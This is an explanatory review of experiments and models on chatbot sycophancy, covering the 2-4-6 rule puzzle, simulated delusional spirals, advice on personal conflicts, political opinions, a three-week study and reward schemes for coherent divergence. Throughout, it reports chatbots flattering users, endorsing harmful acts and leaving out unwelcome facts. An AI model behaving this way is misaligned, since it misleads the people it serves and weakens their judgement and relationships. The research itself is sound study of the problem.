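To test their prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though an obvious guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. After the first round, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and its instructions varied between groups.

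| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game without instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

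People were five times as likely to find the rule with random sequences as with the ordinary chatbot. Those who used the ordinary chatbot also became more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 when the sequences contradicted it. Overall, 8.4% of people given sequences that fitted their guess found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those given sequences that contradicted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

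A fifth group had a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. A smaller share found it with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that people can miss the truth even when a chatbot isn't told to flatter them. People who saw random sequences did better than those who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess. This may be because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still rises in equal steps, so people could swap one overly narrow rule for another.

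Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm users' guesses. Their test counted the two as equivalent if their discovery rates differed by no more than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is larger than either group's discovery rate, so the result is weak evidence that the two had similar effects. The advantage of random sequences is more secure, although about 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if a sixth of the random group had dropped out and failed, its discovery rate would still be about 25%.

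The task was short and abstract, and participants had no reason to care whether the rule was about even numbers. A founder who has spent months on a plan may be harder to sway either way.

### Delusional spirals

In a longer conversation, the user's opinion affects the chatbot's next reply, which affects the user's next opinion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Delusional spiralling is their term for a user's growing confidence in a false belief over many exchanges. They mention almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, including those of people who believed they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

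In the simulation, a user starts out 50% sure of a claim that is in fact true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, affirming the claim with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the claim and a 40% chance of opposing it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
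4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

The share of replies that are sycophantic is called π. The simplest user is naive and treats every reply as impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it supports. Twelve more reports against the claim than for it make her over 99% sure it is false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral and counted how often it happened in 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π.

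Fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot ended this way, compared with half of those with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

If *p* is the user's confidence in the true claim, the next report supports the claim with probability π*p* + (1 − π) × 0.6. When π is 0.8, this probability is 52% for a user who is 50% sure, but only 36% for one who is 30% sure. Below about 47.5% confidence, the average report moves her further from the truth. A few misleading reports early on can therefore lower her confidence enough that later reports tend to lower it further. When π is below one-sixth, there is no such threshold, but the reports move her towards the truth less than impartial ones would.

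Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero, so false information alone can't explain the effect.

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making anything up but let it choose which true fact to report. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose. When the user doubts the true claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot will report genuine evidence for the wrong view in 64% of rounds, because that is the chance that at least one of the two facts supports her doubt (1 − 0.6² = 64%). A chatbot that cites a real source for every statement can therefore still mislead people by leaving facts out.

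### When the user knows

The other remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how often they occur, so she estimates that frequency, π, along with whether the claim is true. If the chatbot agrees with her suspiciously often, she infers that π is high, gives its reports little weight and stays near 50% confidence in the claim.

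This protects her well, though not completely. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the chart of spiral rates goes up to only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive ones. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, because constant agreement is easy to spot. A chatbot that could report only true facts misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truth leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

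Probability theory explains why these rates are so low. When people who correctly understand where their evidence comes from are 99% sure of something, they are wrong about one time in a hundred. If they start at 50%, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. This limit applies to the informed user on average across the levels of π she considers possible, though her risk can be higher at a particular level. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but the large risk falls on users who reason well from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter when so many people use chatbots, quoting Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

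Real conversations provide some evidence of the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. The sample consisted of conversations about delusions, so it can't show how common such conversations are. Since the researchers didn't vary the chatbots' behaviour, the better fit is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide.

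### Users who expect some flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reaches a more reassuring conclusion, using a model in which people know roughly how much sycophancy to expect. Suppose two founders of similar companies forecast their subscriber numbers, one expecting 12,000 and the other 8,000. The chatbot's own evidence points to 10,000, but it shifts its answer by 1,000 towards each founder's forecast, telling the optimist 11,000 and the pessimist 9,000.

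If both founders expect a shift of 1,000, they subtract it and recover the 10,000. If they then give that figure and their own forecasts equal weight, they end up at 11,000 and 9,000. The gap between them has halved, and both have moved towards the chatbot's evidence.

| Actual shift | Shift the founders expect | Final forecasts | Gap (4,000 before the advice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 and 9,000 | 2,000 |
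| 1,000 | None | 11,500 and 8,500 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 and 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 12,500 and 7,500 | 5,000 |

In general, the gap changes by

*w* × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ],

where *w* is the weight on the advice, β is the actual shift, β̄ is the expected shift and Δμ is the original gap. If people's expectations are right on average, sycophancy cancels out and advice brings them closer together. People who underestimate it converge less. They move apart only if the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the original gap. Uncertainty about the shift also matters, because it makes people give the advice less weight.

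In March 2026, 1,510 American adults took part in an experiment. Each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, sharing $3 with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In randomly chosen tasks they then decided alone, talked to a chatbot with an ordinary level of sycophancy, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

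The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations were supportive and people barely converged, by 0.03 standard deviations, but they didn't move apart either.

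Few researchers expected this result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The result appeared across different kinds of decision, with estimates pointing towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only sign of divergence that approached statistical significance was in a question about the price of coffee. The ordinary chatbot was not unusually frank, since about three-quarters of 102 other models gave less one-sided first replies to the same messages.

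The experiment is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can improve decisions, but it doesn't prove that people discount the sycophancy. In the table above, founders who expect no shift also converge, as long as the shift is small. The ordinary chatbot still raised opposing considerations and supplied facts, which could have helped even people who believed everything it said. The best sign of discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, though they may have differed in other ways. Most participants probably also felt less strongly about these tasks than the founder does about the meal-kit company.

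### Noticing what is missing

The users in both theories reason correctly from what they believe about the chatbot, so whether sycophancy misleads them depends on those beliefs. Batista and Griffiths assume that people mistake selected examples for a fair sample, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* assumes that they know, on average, how slanted the advice is. The theories also differ in what users can learn from the chatbot. Advice that combines real evidence with a slant is useful once the user corrects for the slant. Examples that depend only on the user's hypothesis give no evidence about whether it is true, so a founder who realised this would stay at 60%.

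*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for selection in the evidence they see when they know exactly how it works. Participants in Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

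In one task, people estimated the average of six numbers. They saw 150, guessed that the average was above 100, and then saw 110, 130 and 70. The other two numbers were hidden but had to be below 100. The best estimate for each was 70, which made the best estimate of the average 100. Ignoring the hidden numbers gives 115. People who had to work out for themselves that the hidden numbers were low answered 108 on average, while a comparison group who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number answered 99.

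That average combines people who responded very differently. Across this and two similar versions of the experiment, 60% of participants had a most common response that was either fully correct or ignored the hidden numbers entirely. Both theories may therefore describe some users. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't reduce the error, but a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers participants couldn't see cut it by about half. Apparently, many people hadn't thought about the missing evidence.

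Warnings about a chatbot's general behaviour seem to help less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to take their side. Some people saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But their belief that they had been in the right was only 0.08 standard deviations weaker than that of people who saw no banner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

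The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error included reductions of up to 0.19. Its participants also had eight exchanges to learn how the chatbot behaved, whereas Chandra and colleagues' informed user had 100. The banner included a warning that the chatbot might be biased, but no information about what the chatbot had left out. By contrast, Enke's reminder directed attention to the missing numbers, and participants knew enough about the selection rule to estimate them. A founder who reads that a chatbot tends to agree still doesn't know how many unprofitable companies it left out.

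## Experiments on people who talk to agreeable chatbots

If an agreeable chatbot leaves out unwelcome evidence, people who talk to it should become more confident in what they already believe. Several teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that either took their side or didn't, mostly in conversations about personal conflicts and politics. The results depend a good deal on the kind of chatbot the researchers used for comparison.

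Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on personal conflicts, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Myra Cheng also led the work on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

### How often models take the user's side

Before testing people, the team measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones, which came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. GPT-4o labelled every reply, and the researchers calculated

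endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit disapprovals).

The paper's abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. People endorsed 39% of actions and the models averaged 87%, a difference of about 48 points on these requests, so the models endorsed actions more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, lists every rate, from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the chart in the Science paper the same way, with models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

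These rates exclude replies that were neutral or only implicitly supportive, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. This removed 68% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all replies, people explicitly endorsed the action in 12% and disapproved in 19%, while GPT-4o endorsed it in 19% and disapproved in 2%. Mistral-7B endorsed actions in 11% of replies, slightly less often than people did, but disapproved in only 3%. A large part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from how rarely the models disapproved.

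The team also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the crowd had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate for these posts is 0% because the researchers selected only posts on which the crowd blamed the writer. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek.

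Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the method in a letter to Science, *Social Calibration of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and, as quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". Cheng's team concede in their published response that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. The Reddit posts are closer to asking "was I wrong?", where the person expects a verdict on the quarrel, than to asking an editor to fix the grammar of an angry email.

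### Advice about who was in the wrong

The team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being one of four Reddit users whom the crowd had blamed. One had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended their actions or said they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated themselves on seven-point scales. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

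The table gives the average for people who received sycophantic replies minus the average for those who received critical ones.

| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the supposed writer | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
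| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements: that the participant should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change so that it would not happen again. In the live chats, the effects estimated from the published confidence intervals were about 0.6 standard deviations on people's belief that they were right and about 0.25 on their willingness to repair the relationship. Both effects were smaller than those for imagined conflicts. People know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does, which may make them harder to sway.

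The messages are the closest thing to a measure of behaviour. Among people who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. However, nobody received these messages, and apologising is easier when the quarrel is imaginary.

In one experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. In another, half the participants thought a person had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. Neither change detectably affected how much the replies swayed people's judgement. Participants who thought an AI had written the text rated its quality lower and trusted it less, but it still influenced them. In the experiment with warning banners, lower trust in the chatbot also did little to weaken its influence. People who considered their adviser objective were swayed more.

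### Whether agreement raised conviction or criticism lowered it

The live chats compared two extremes, with each chatbot's verdict set before the user typed anything. In the instructions, printed in the earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

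The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and any of them who felt more in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot were not mistaken. The critical chatbot told participants like these that they had not behaved well.

On the seven-point scale, participants' belief that they were right averaged roughly 5.2 in the agreement group and 4.2 in the criticism group. If they would have averaged 4.7 without any advice, agreement raised their conviction by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point. If they would have averaged 5.2, criticism caused the whole difference. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it had no neutral group. The paper acknowledges this and explains that participants often took "neutral" replies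 as approval.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the experiment with warning banners, worked on the paper with Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee. The neutral chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that wrote a reply without instructions to take a side. A second step removed any validating language.

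In another experiment, with 1,099 people, they compared the effects of one conversation about a conflict with either this neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, and were no less inclined to consider that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the results in Science, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing you are right. But it suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

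Criticism may have worked by introducing the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned how the other person might see the matter in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical one did so much more often. The researchers did not vary this feature separately, so they present it only as a possible explanation.

### Political opinions

Experiments on politics provide a better test of this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 Americans hold short conversations with chatbots. Participants rated their opinions and certainty before and after the conversation, so the researchers could see which way each chatbot moved people.

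Vladimir Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), a news report, describes the three designs.

| Experiment | Participants | Topics and models | Kinds of chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,083 | Gun control, with GPT-4o | Validating, questioning, without special instructions, or talking about cats and dogs |
| 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with GPT-5 | As in the first experiment |
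| 3 | 1,183 | Tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Validating or disagreeing, each with or without facts |

The conversations about pets served as a control, since they involved a chatbot but not the political topic. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. Agreement and criticism therefore each appear to influence political opinions. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

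The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts were mainly responsible for making people's opinions more extreme and certain, while validation was mainly responsible for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is consistent with the argument that selected evidence can mislead people without flattery. It also suggests that if a company tried to fix sycophancy by removing compliments, users would enjoy the chatbot less but might still develop more extreme views, as long as it kept choosing facts to suit them.

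Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to favour a particular side. In the conflict experiments, some participants likewise described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". About 7% of participants mentioned its objectivity in their written comments, compared with 8% for the critical chatbot.

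### Three weeks of conversations

Because people who confide in a chatbot usually do so more than once, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot each had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns.

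Participants chose from 16 kinds of personal problem. Each involved something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these problems because agreement could do some harm. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

The main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The measure *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a *d* of 0.20 means the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation.

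| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | *d* | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 | Yes |
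| Time spent with other people | Almost the same | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Almost the same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher | 0.06 | No |

These effects are small. With a *d* of 0.20, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. People reported enjoying contact with their friends and family slightly less, but they did not see less of them.

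The results for intellectual humility and self-image are reassuring. After a dozen conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no less willing to accept that they might be wrong than those who used the neutral one. Unlike in the political experiments, the two groups also hardly differed in how they rated themselves against the average person. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling more certain of their own view than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. As with personal conflicts, the effect on certainty appeared mostly in comparison with a chatbot that argued back.

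People can act on bad advice, for example by ending a friendship, without becoming surer of their opinions. The group that talked to the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to follow the chatbot's advice than the other two groups, and that advice was more self-centred and gave less weight to other people's interests.

### Why friends might seem less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic chatbot makes people expect more from each other. People have to explain the background to a friend, who may misunderstand it or disagree, whereas the chatbot's replies sound understanding from the first one. Three smaller experiments tested parts of this explanation.

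In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from a conversation about it with someone close to them or with an AI. They wanted more emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) from people than from an AI, but about as much practical information from either. Another 391 people then talked to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), the two things the first group had wanted more from people, but no higher for practical information.

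A third group, of 592 people, named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. After one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them than those who had talked to the neutral one (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were stronger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

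In the three-week experiment, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot accounted statistically for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This supports the explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood participants felt. Someone having a bad month with friends might have felt both less satisfied with them and better understood by the chatbot.

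The comparison with the neutral chatbot also leaves some doubt about why satisfaction was lower. Sycophantic conversations may have reduced it, or thinking through a problem with a neutral chatbot may have improved people's dealings with others. A group without a chatbot could have helped to settle this, but it answered only the opening and closing surveys, while the researchers measured social satisfaction weekly. They had also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome rather than a main prediction, so this result particularly needs replicating.

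Nearly 16% of chatbot users did not finish all 12 conversations, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. This suggests that lonely or credulous users are not the only ones who respond to sycophancy, at least in these mild forms.

### Which chatbot people choose

Companies have a commercial interest in whether people return to agreeable chatbots. After the live chats about real conflicts, people said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again than the critical one. They also rated its replies higher, and reported 8% more trust in its ability and 9% more in its moral character. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them.

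To let people compare the chatbots directly, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds for three turns each, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The order in which they tried the chatbots made no difference.

Whichever of the three chatbots people chose, they were about equally likely to say they had picked the one with the most useful advice. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective. The experiment did not test what people learned, so a chatbot they didn't choose could have taught them more.

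Still, 45.4% of people in the three-way choice preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, sycophantic personas scored no higher than an ordinary chatbot. The evidence that people dislike criticism is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always want more praise.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer the behaviour that harms their judgement. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Ibrahim and colleagues add that letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to be enough, because many would pick the flattering one. These experiments measured what people said they would do next, or one choice they made after a few minutes. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update provide stronger evidence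 that such preferences affect companies, because they measured actual return visits and found that users came back more often to the agreeable version.

### Instructed chatbots and ordinary ones

Researchers had instructed almost all of these chatbots to be sycophantic. This made the comparisons cleaner, since the same model could be used with and without sycophancy, but a commercial chatbot may agree less often or in subtler ways.

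Cheng and colleagues checked how realistic their sycophantic chatbot was by having ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations. The ordinary models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did, or slightly less often. However, these conversations already contained the sycophantic chatbot's replies, and a model tends to stay consistent with what comes before. The check is also better evidence about those two models, which newer models have since replaced, than about chatbots in general.

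Chatbots can have some effect on users even without instructions to agree. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people's confidence rose by 0.24 standard deviations with the chatbot that had no instructions on choosing sequences. The effects in the three-week experiment were similar in size, though that experiment dealt with personal matters such as a quarrel with a sister, which are very different from a guess about even numbers.

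Most of the outcomes are also self-reported, and participants gave these reports soon after hearing the chatbot's opinion for several minutes. Some may have repeated its verdict because it seemed to be the expected answer, and such conformity could fade by the next day. Nobody checked whether the people in the live chats later apologised. A stronger experiment would recruit both parties to a current disagreement, give one of them a chatbot, and ask the other a month later whether anything had improved.

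Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is reasonable if the effects last, but a three-week study is too short to show whether they do. A drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction could grow over years of use, particularly if chatbots remember their users, or it could disappear once the novelty wears off.

### Surer of themselves, but not more alike

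The political experiments are the best evidence here that agreeable chatbots entrench opinions, because they measured people's views before and after the conversations. But entrenchment can push people's views further apart rather than make them more alike. Suppose two people rate their support for gun control at 30 and 70 out of 100, and each talks to a chatbot that moves them five points further in the direction they already lean. They end up at 25 and 75, so the gap grows from 40 points to 50.

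Conflicts between people can hide this difference, because each person rates whether they themselves are right. Suppose the meal-kit founder and a business partner fall out over who caused the losses, and each consults a sycophantic chatbot. Both might then rate their belief that they are right at 6 out of 7. Their scores would match, but they would disagree more firmly than before about who should apologise.

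None of these experiments was designed to measure how far apart people were as a group. Sycophancy could bring some people closer together. If two people score 70 and 95 out of 100 in support for gun control, both can move towards 100, but the one at 95 has less room to move, so the gap between them can shrink. A chatbot might also give thousands of people the same self-centred advice about their different quarrels, which would make their behaviour more alike without changing their political views.

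The Financial Times' data editor argues that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement, a claim that Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) contrasts with the experiments on conflicts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people moved closer together after talking to an ordinary chatbot that mostly supported their leanings, which fits this view. The same chatbot can both flatter and correct people, for example by taking someone's side in a quarrel but pointing out their mistake about a tax bill. To find out which tendency is stronger in everyday use, researchers would need to give people an ordinary commercial chatbot for several months and track both how certain each person is and how far apart their opinions are.

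## Rewarding unexpected answers that hold together

In the experiments on personal conflicts, the critical chatbots had to find fault with everyone, including people who had behaved well. A reward for disagreement would train the same habit into a chatbot. A reward for coherent divergence needs to measure both how far an answer departs from what people predicted and how good it is.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, apply both tests to creative writing by AI. They count a response as creative only if it is both unlike a set of ordinary responses and high in quality. They score each property between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores. If they added the scores, gibberish with 1 for difference and 0 for quality would tie with a response that scored 0.5 on both. Multiplying gives the gibberish 0 and the other response 0.25.

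The table gives invented scores to five replies to the meal-kit founder.

| Reply | Departure | Quality | Reward for agreement (1 − departure) | Reward for difference (departure) | Departure × quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This is a brilliant plan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| "Yes, start in one city", with a reason | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "Meal kits never work" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
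| "Deliver by hot-air balloon" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| "You lose $4 a box, so try collection points" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A reward for agreement doesn't distinguish the flattery from the sound advice about starting in one city, and a reward for difference ranks the balloon answer first. Multiplying quality by departure ranks the collection points answer first, but it scores sound agreement barely above the empty contradiction. A chatbot trained on that reward alone would learn to avoid agreeing, even after the founder had raised the price to $38 and fixed the plan. One solution is to reward quality in every answer and treat departure as a bonus, for example with quality × (1 + departure). The collection points answer then scores 1.53, the sound agreement 0.99, and the other three no more than 0.22.

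The departure test also depends on whose predictions it uses. The $4 loss surprises the founder, but any accountant would expect a competent adviser to mention it. Albalak and colleagues measure departure from a model's own ordinary answers, so a reply that every model gives would score low even if it was new to the user. Economists have designed payment schemes that instead compare people's answers with what other people say or predict.

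### A higher price for a rare match

In the ESP game, a player who recognised a woodcock did better by typing "bird", because her partner was more likely to type it too. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, change this by paying more for matching on a rare answer. They keep a public record of how often people have given each answer. If *R* is an answer's share of that record, then

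payment = *C*/*R* if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't,

where *C* is a constant that sets the size of the payments. Suppose that "woodcock" makes up 5% of past answers and "bird" 80%. With *C* = 1, a match on "woodcock" pays 20 and a match on "bird" pays 1.25. The player thinks her partner will type "woodcock" with probability 0.3 and "bird" with probability 0.7, so she expects 0.3/0.05 = 6 from "woodcock" and 0.7/0.8, or about 0.9, from "bird".

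A player who hasn't looked at the picture expects a partner to type each word at its recorded rate, *R*. Since a match pays 1/*R*, the player's expected payment is *R* × 1/*R* = 1 for every word. If the organiser subtracts 1 from every payment, a player who guesses from the record averages zero and has no reason to take part.

A person earns the most under this scheme by answering honestly if what they see raises their estimate for the true answer by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. Seeing the woodcock raised the player's estimate for "woodcock" sixfold, from 5% to 30%, and lowered her estimate for "bird". But suppose many people mistake woodcocks for snipes, another brown wading bird, and the picture raises her estimate for "snipe" tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. She would then earn more by wrongly typing "snipe".

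The record must also be close to what people already believe. If the organiser starts it at 50% for each word, "bird" pays 2 for a match, and the player expects 1.4 from it and only 0.6 from "woodcock". Everyone will then type "bird" until the record is close to their beliefs. Faltings and colleagues call this behaviour helpful, because it moves the record towards the true frequencies as long as people's shared beliefs are more accurate than the record. But the organiser learns nothing about the particular picture from these answers. Faltings and colleagues also prove that no scheme can get honest answers for every possible set of starting beliefs. Two people with different starting beliefs can see different things and still expect the same answers from others, so any payment rule gives them the same reason to choose the same answer.

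Their theory assumes that players don't collude and take part only once. Google's players broke both assumptions by playing repeatedly and copying words such as "carcinoma" from each other. If everyone typed "woodcock" for every picture, each match would earn 20 at first. The reward would fall towards 1 as the word made up more of the record, but by then the players could have moved to another rare word.

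### More common than people predicted

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a scheme in 2004 that doesn't need a record of past answers. In his Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. A person scores well for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If the person gives answer *k*, the score is

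ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

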